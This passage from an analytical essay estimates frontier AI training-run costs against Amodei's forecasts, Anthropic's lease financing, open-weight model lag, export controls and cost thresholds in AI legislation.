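Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was using internally by February 2026, needs a separate calculation because most of its training must have taken place in 2025. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute that year. January and February would add at most $3 billion, a third of the half-year's bill, and probably less because spending was rising. That makes $9.8 billion, so Anthropic could not quite have paid for a $10 billion run even if it had spent all of its compute on Mythos for fourteen months. Counting only the $4.1 billion of R&D compute in 2025 lowers the maximum to about $7 billion. If final runs took the same 10 to 23 percent of that $4.1 billion, all of the year's final runs together cost $0.4 billion to $0.9 billion. A $1 billion Mythos run is therefore possible, but would have taken an unusually large part of the budget.

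The ceiling is less useful for a run that lasts several quarters, since each quarter adds to what the company could have spent on it. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A $10 billion run over those nine months would have taken 53 percent of that total, which is very unlikely, but the total alone does not rule it out. The ceiling also covers only costs that Anthropic recorded as expenses in the period, such as rent and depreciation. The hardware used for a run could have cost its owner many times more.

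OpenAI's budget of $50 billion a year comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, so the budget alone doesn't rule out a $10 billion run in 2026. The number of chips needed makes such a run less plausible. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the middle of Denain and Wu's range, $10 billion buys 4.4 billion chip-hours, or about 2.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. From the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed, Epoch AI estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s for all its work at the end of 2025. If that number triples in 2026 along with the budget, the run would still use about 40 percent of OpenAI's chips for three months.

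OpenAI's past allocation also suggests a smaller number. R&D took a little over half of its compute budget in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The same share of $50 billion would be about $27 billion. If final runs took 10 to 23 percent of that, they would cost $2.6 billion to $6.1 billion in total.

Google is harder to assess because its chips also serve cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind in 2025 ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. At the upper end, Google could have done a larger training run than OpenAI could, but there is no separate computing bill to check the estimate against.

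### Clusters and contracts

Amodei's $100 billion forecast for 2027 is most plausible if it refers to the price of hardware. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of buying the hardware used for leading training runs had grown 2.5 times a year. If that growth continued from GPT-4's $800 million, the hardware for a leading run would cost about $26 billion at the end of 2026.

A second estimate comes from the size of actual data centres. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3 times a year, since xAI opened Colossus 1 in August 2024. On Cottier and colleagues' figures, chips deliver about 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, so the cost of the largest site should rise about 2.4 times a year. Colossus 1 had about 100,000 H100s, so it would have cost about $4 billion at an assumed $40,000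 per chip, including the servers, networking and buildings.

| Starting point | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Reaches $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's hardware, growing 2.5 times a year | $26 billion | $65 billion | Mid-2028 |
| Colossus 1, growing 2.4 times a year | $30 billion | $72 billion | Spring 2028 |

The price of Colossus 1 is an assumption, and both rows project past growth forward. Still, their dates for the first $100 billion site are fairly close to each other and only a few months after Amodei's. A company could reach $100 billion sooner by linking several sites for one run.

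Amodei predicted only that companies would aspire to build $100 billion clusters by 2027, and they already do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest AI companies as planning deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. These plans are better evidence of the ambition than of a single $100 billion cluster, because a deployment can be spread over many sites and several years.

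Compute commitments are larger still, but they are not money already spent. Nolan reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure. Since the start of 2025 it has spent roughly $26 billion on compute, equal to 3 percent of its commitments. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same contrast in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, noting that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion in cash.

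Rubio-Licht reports that about $448 billion of the commitments falls due before the end of 2030. Spread evenly from October 2026, that is about $105 billion a year, compared with a current rate of close to $40 billion. The money will pay for training and inference on many clusters, so the total can't be compared with Amodei's figure for a single cluster. If Anthropic's spending kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of about $160 billion by the third quarter of 2027, which is more than the commitments would cover. Mowshowitz also expects the company to need more.

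### The forecasts by measure

| Forecast | Measure | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion in 2024 | Final run | Missed at OpenAI, where all final runs together cost about $500 million (estimate) |
| | A company's annual R&D compute | Exceeded: about $5 billion at OpenAI (estimate) |
| $10 billion in 2025 | Final run | Missed at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose entire R&D compute was about $9 billion and $4 billion (estimates) |
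| More than $10 billion in 2026 | Final run | Ruled out at Anthropic within the first half or third quarter; unlikely at OpenAI; unknown at Google |
| | A company's annual R&D compute | Very probably met at OpenAI, and probably at Anthropic |
| $100 billion by 2027 | Final run | Very unlikely: twice OpenAI's whole compute budget for 2026 |
| | Ambition to build a cluster | Largely met, if a deployment across several sites counts |
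| | Completed cluster at one site | Undecided; past growth points to 2028 |
| Cottier and colleagues: about $1 billion by the start of 2027 | Final run | Plausible, but unconfirmed |

Amodei's forecast of models "better than most humans at most things" depended partly on spending $10 billion or $100 billion per model. Single runs have probably not cost that much yet, so the forecast hasn't been tested on his terms. Still, capabilities have advanced a long way on cheaper runs. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, 25 percent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, and 6 percent credited it with a substantial contribution. But mathematics is only one of the "most things" in the forecast, and models have done less well at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research, and none met the standard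 it expects of its employees on any task (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). Those employees are specialists, though, so a model could fall short of that standard and still do the work better than most people.

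## Who can afford to compete

In the Norges Bank Investment Management interview, Tangen suggested that very few organisations could build a leading model if it cost $10 billion. Amodei agreed, though he expected plenty of business in smaller models. Anthropic's funding at the time, a little over $8 billion, would not have covered a $10 billion run.

Probably nobody has paid for a $10 billion run yet, so the inference can't be tested at that price. But OpenAI and Anthropic probably each spend more than $10 billion a year on R&D compute, and a company that wants to keep up with them needs money on a similar scale.

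### Renting clusters with borrowed money

Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, about 17 times the June 2024 total. Nearly half of the $141 billion came from a single $65 billion round in May 2026, which *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) describes. The total would pay for fourteen $10 billion training runs at rental prices, but buying the hardware for one of them would cost roughly $80 billion to $170 billion.

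The largest technology companies can buy hardware on that scale out of their own budgets. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Alphabet, Google's parent, up to $185 billion. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year, because it rents nearly everything.

Epoch AI traced how this works in an August 2026 case study. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres. Much of the financing came together in early 2026, before revenue jumped. The larger part paid for more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's in-house AI chips:

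1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. AI XPV Platform, a company created for this one transaction, borrows $34.5 billion against the promised rent. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo lead the lenders.
3. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the systems arrive, so the debt never runs far ahead of the equipment that secures it.
4. AI XPV Platform buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent pays the interest and repays the debt.
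5. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the systems. Broadcom then covers what the protected lenders are still owed, up to a reported $29 billion.

Broadcom gains from each TPU system that goes into service, so it has a reason to take this risk. Its promise covers $30 billion of the debt.

| Group of lenders | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's backing | Repayment after a default |
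|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | After A1 and A2 |

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders, which would come to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Broadcom's backing is worth less than this to the A2 lenders, because part of the difference reflects that they are repaid before the B lenders.

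The buildings have similar financing. Developers borrowed about $15.2 billion to build five data centres, which they will lease to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google has promised to absorb part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying rent. In return, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer of one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York State.

Investors were therefore willing to finance a cluster that Anthropic could not have bought, but they lent only 13 percent of the TPU money without Broadcom's backing. A company in Anthropic's position needs less cash than the price of a cluster suggests, but it does need suppliers willing to back its financing. Google sells Anthropic chips, backs the rent on its data centres, owns shares in it and competes with it. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes filing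 exhibits that also let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. The notes in the title cover chip rent, and their interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. At 9 percent a year, $1 billion of deferred rent becomes a debt of about $1.5 billion after five years.

Amodei told Tangen in 2024 that Anthropic worked with both Google and Amazon to stay as independent as it could. Having more suppliers helps Anthropic bargain, but it still has to pay them. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure contracts, of which Anthropic can't cancel 70 percent. Most of its customers have made no such commitment, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*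 (2026) points out that, for the leases Anthropic had signed but not started by the end of June, landlords and lenders also suffer if sales fall short, because the capacity is on their balance sheets.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for Anthropic and OpenAI, whose revenue was growing very quickly, but it is much less clear for a newcomer with no sales. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone (another lender) want to extend the arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the first deal's price, that would cost up to $700 billion, so even the established companies will need far more lenders than they have found so far.

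### How much compute the leaders hold

Epoch AI estimates how many H100-equivalents of compute the five largest frontier developers were using in December 2025, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
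| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

A 90-day, $10 billion training run takes about 2.1 million H100s. On the median estimates, none of the five had that many at the end of 2025, so none could have done such a run even by stopping all other work. All five had the roughly 210,000 needed for a $1 billion run.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working supply at about 16 million if chips take three months to install after sale, and 12 million if they take six. The five therefore used 38 percent of the supply under the first assumption and about half under the second. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative and thinks the share was probably under half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, cloud customers' own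 software, smaller developers' models and open-weight models.

A sixth company could in principle have rented enough for a $1 billion run, which would have taken about 2 percent of the compute outside the five. Renting has since become harder. Hourly prices for AI chips rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, most likely because of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from Elon Musk's company for up to $15 billion a year. Musk's company had built one of the largest clusters in the world and then leased it to a competitor, so the price of a cluster can't be all that keeps companies from the frontier.

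The leaders' share is also likely to grow. Suppose, as Epoch AI does for illustration, that OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute, and that theirs quadruples each year while the total triples. Their share then rises by a third each year:

20% × (4/3)^t

The leaders' share of the world's chip supply would pass 40 percent in about two and a half years and 80 percent within five. By then they could no longer pull away simply by outbidding everyone else for existing chips, and could grow hardly any faster than the supply itself. Quadrupling every year would require the industry to more than double its capital spending annually, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI doubts that this is possible unless AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

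### Catching up months later

A company that can't afford to reach the frontier first may still match it later. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this delay for open-weight models, using a benchmark index on which scores from different years are comparable. Each model's delay is the time from the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score to the day the open-weight model's weights became public.

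Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 but was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Nobody released a better open-weight model in the next month, so by 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release. Among earlier models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

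Other measures give somewhat longer delays. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. All these delays are measured from public releases. The leading companies have stronger models in-house for some time before they sell them, so the true gap is wider.

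None of these comparisons measures what the followers spent. General progress alone would not save them much in such a short time. If the compute needed for a given quality falls by a factor of four each year, as Amodei estimated, matching a $10 billion model three months later would still cost $7.1 billion. Patel and Han measured a slower rate in small experiments, a factor of 1.9 per year, which would save even less.

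| Delay | Cost at a fourfold annual fall | Cost at a 1.9-fold annual fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 3 months | $7.1 billion | $8.5 billion |
| 6 months | $5.0 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 12 months | $2.5 billion | $5.3 billion |

A follower that matches the frontier within three months for a small fraction of the cost must be saving money in some other way. It can copy published methods and skip experiments that others have shown to fail, which saves a lot because final runs use only 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute. It can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Or the frontier model may have cost far less than $10 billion.

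Sources disagree about how much distillation contributes. In November 2026 a US official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Moonshot could not query Fable 5.1 before its release, so any distillation from that model, and the training that followed, had to fit into 64 days. Distillation from earlier Claude models could have gone on much longer. Distillation also works best on a model that is already capable, and the follower has to pretrain that model itself. Distillation probably shortens the lag and lowers the cost, but a company still needs a large cluster.

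Followers affect the leaders mainly through their finances. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth, whereas hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for paid work. They describe investors' fear that these cheap models will destroy the leaders' profit margins. That had not happened at Anthropic in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. Customers were evidently willing to pay for a lead of a few months. If they stop, the leaders will find it much harder to borrow for the next cluster.

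### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Amodei's case for the policy depends on the cost of training. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, he argued that AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. By this reasoning, the controls should work better as frontier training gets more expensive. In 2024 he had told Norges Bank Investment Management that the US government might keep China and Russia two or three years behind if it handled the matter well.

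By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese model was three months behind in December 2026. That is a poor result for the forecast, even allowing for distillation and the leaders' unreleased models. One reason may be that leading models have needed fewer chips than Amodei expected. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with at most 10^26 operations. By Denain and Wu's formula, a 90-day run of that size takes between 37,000 and 87,000 H100s. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 chips of that generation, though some were weaker versions made for the Chinese market.

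Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the export controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. Huang has an interest in this argument because Nvidia wants to sell to China. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls may also do more to limit the experiments a company can run and the customers it can serve than to prevent any single training run. Chinese companies could therefore be only slightly behind on benchmarks but at a large disadvantage in running experiments and serving customers.

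### Cost thresholds in law

Legislators have used training costs to regulate the largest developers while sparing small ones. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing, so developers could not have used the lower amortized cost instead. While the bill was under debate, Amodei told Tangen that parts of it resembled Anthropic's own safety policy, but he wondered whether it came too early. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

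A fixed dollar threshold also covers different companies and models as costs change. If spending on leading runs grows 2.4 times a year, a developer whose run cost $100 million in 2024 will spend about $580 million two years later, and more of its smaller rivals will have passed the threshold. Meanwhile, if the cost of a given level of quality falls fourfold a year, as Amodei estimates, a model as good as the original will cost about $6 million and fall below the threshold. The threshold then covers more companies but fewer of the abilities that worried its drafters. SB 1047 would have adjusted the sum for consumer prices, but these change far too slowly to matter here.

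The threshold of 10^26 operations would have excluded most of the Claude models of 2026, although they are far more capable than anything on sale when Newsom vetoed the bill. Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act began with a similar test. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train frontier models. It also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, which would have covered some low-cost followers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced the spending test with a revenue test of more than $500 million a year.

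Revenue is easier to verify than the cost of a training run, and regulators don't have to decide which experiments to count. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 alone was more than thirty times the threshold. But a developer that is funded by investors and gives its model away could match the frontier within months and still fall below the revenue threshold.
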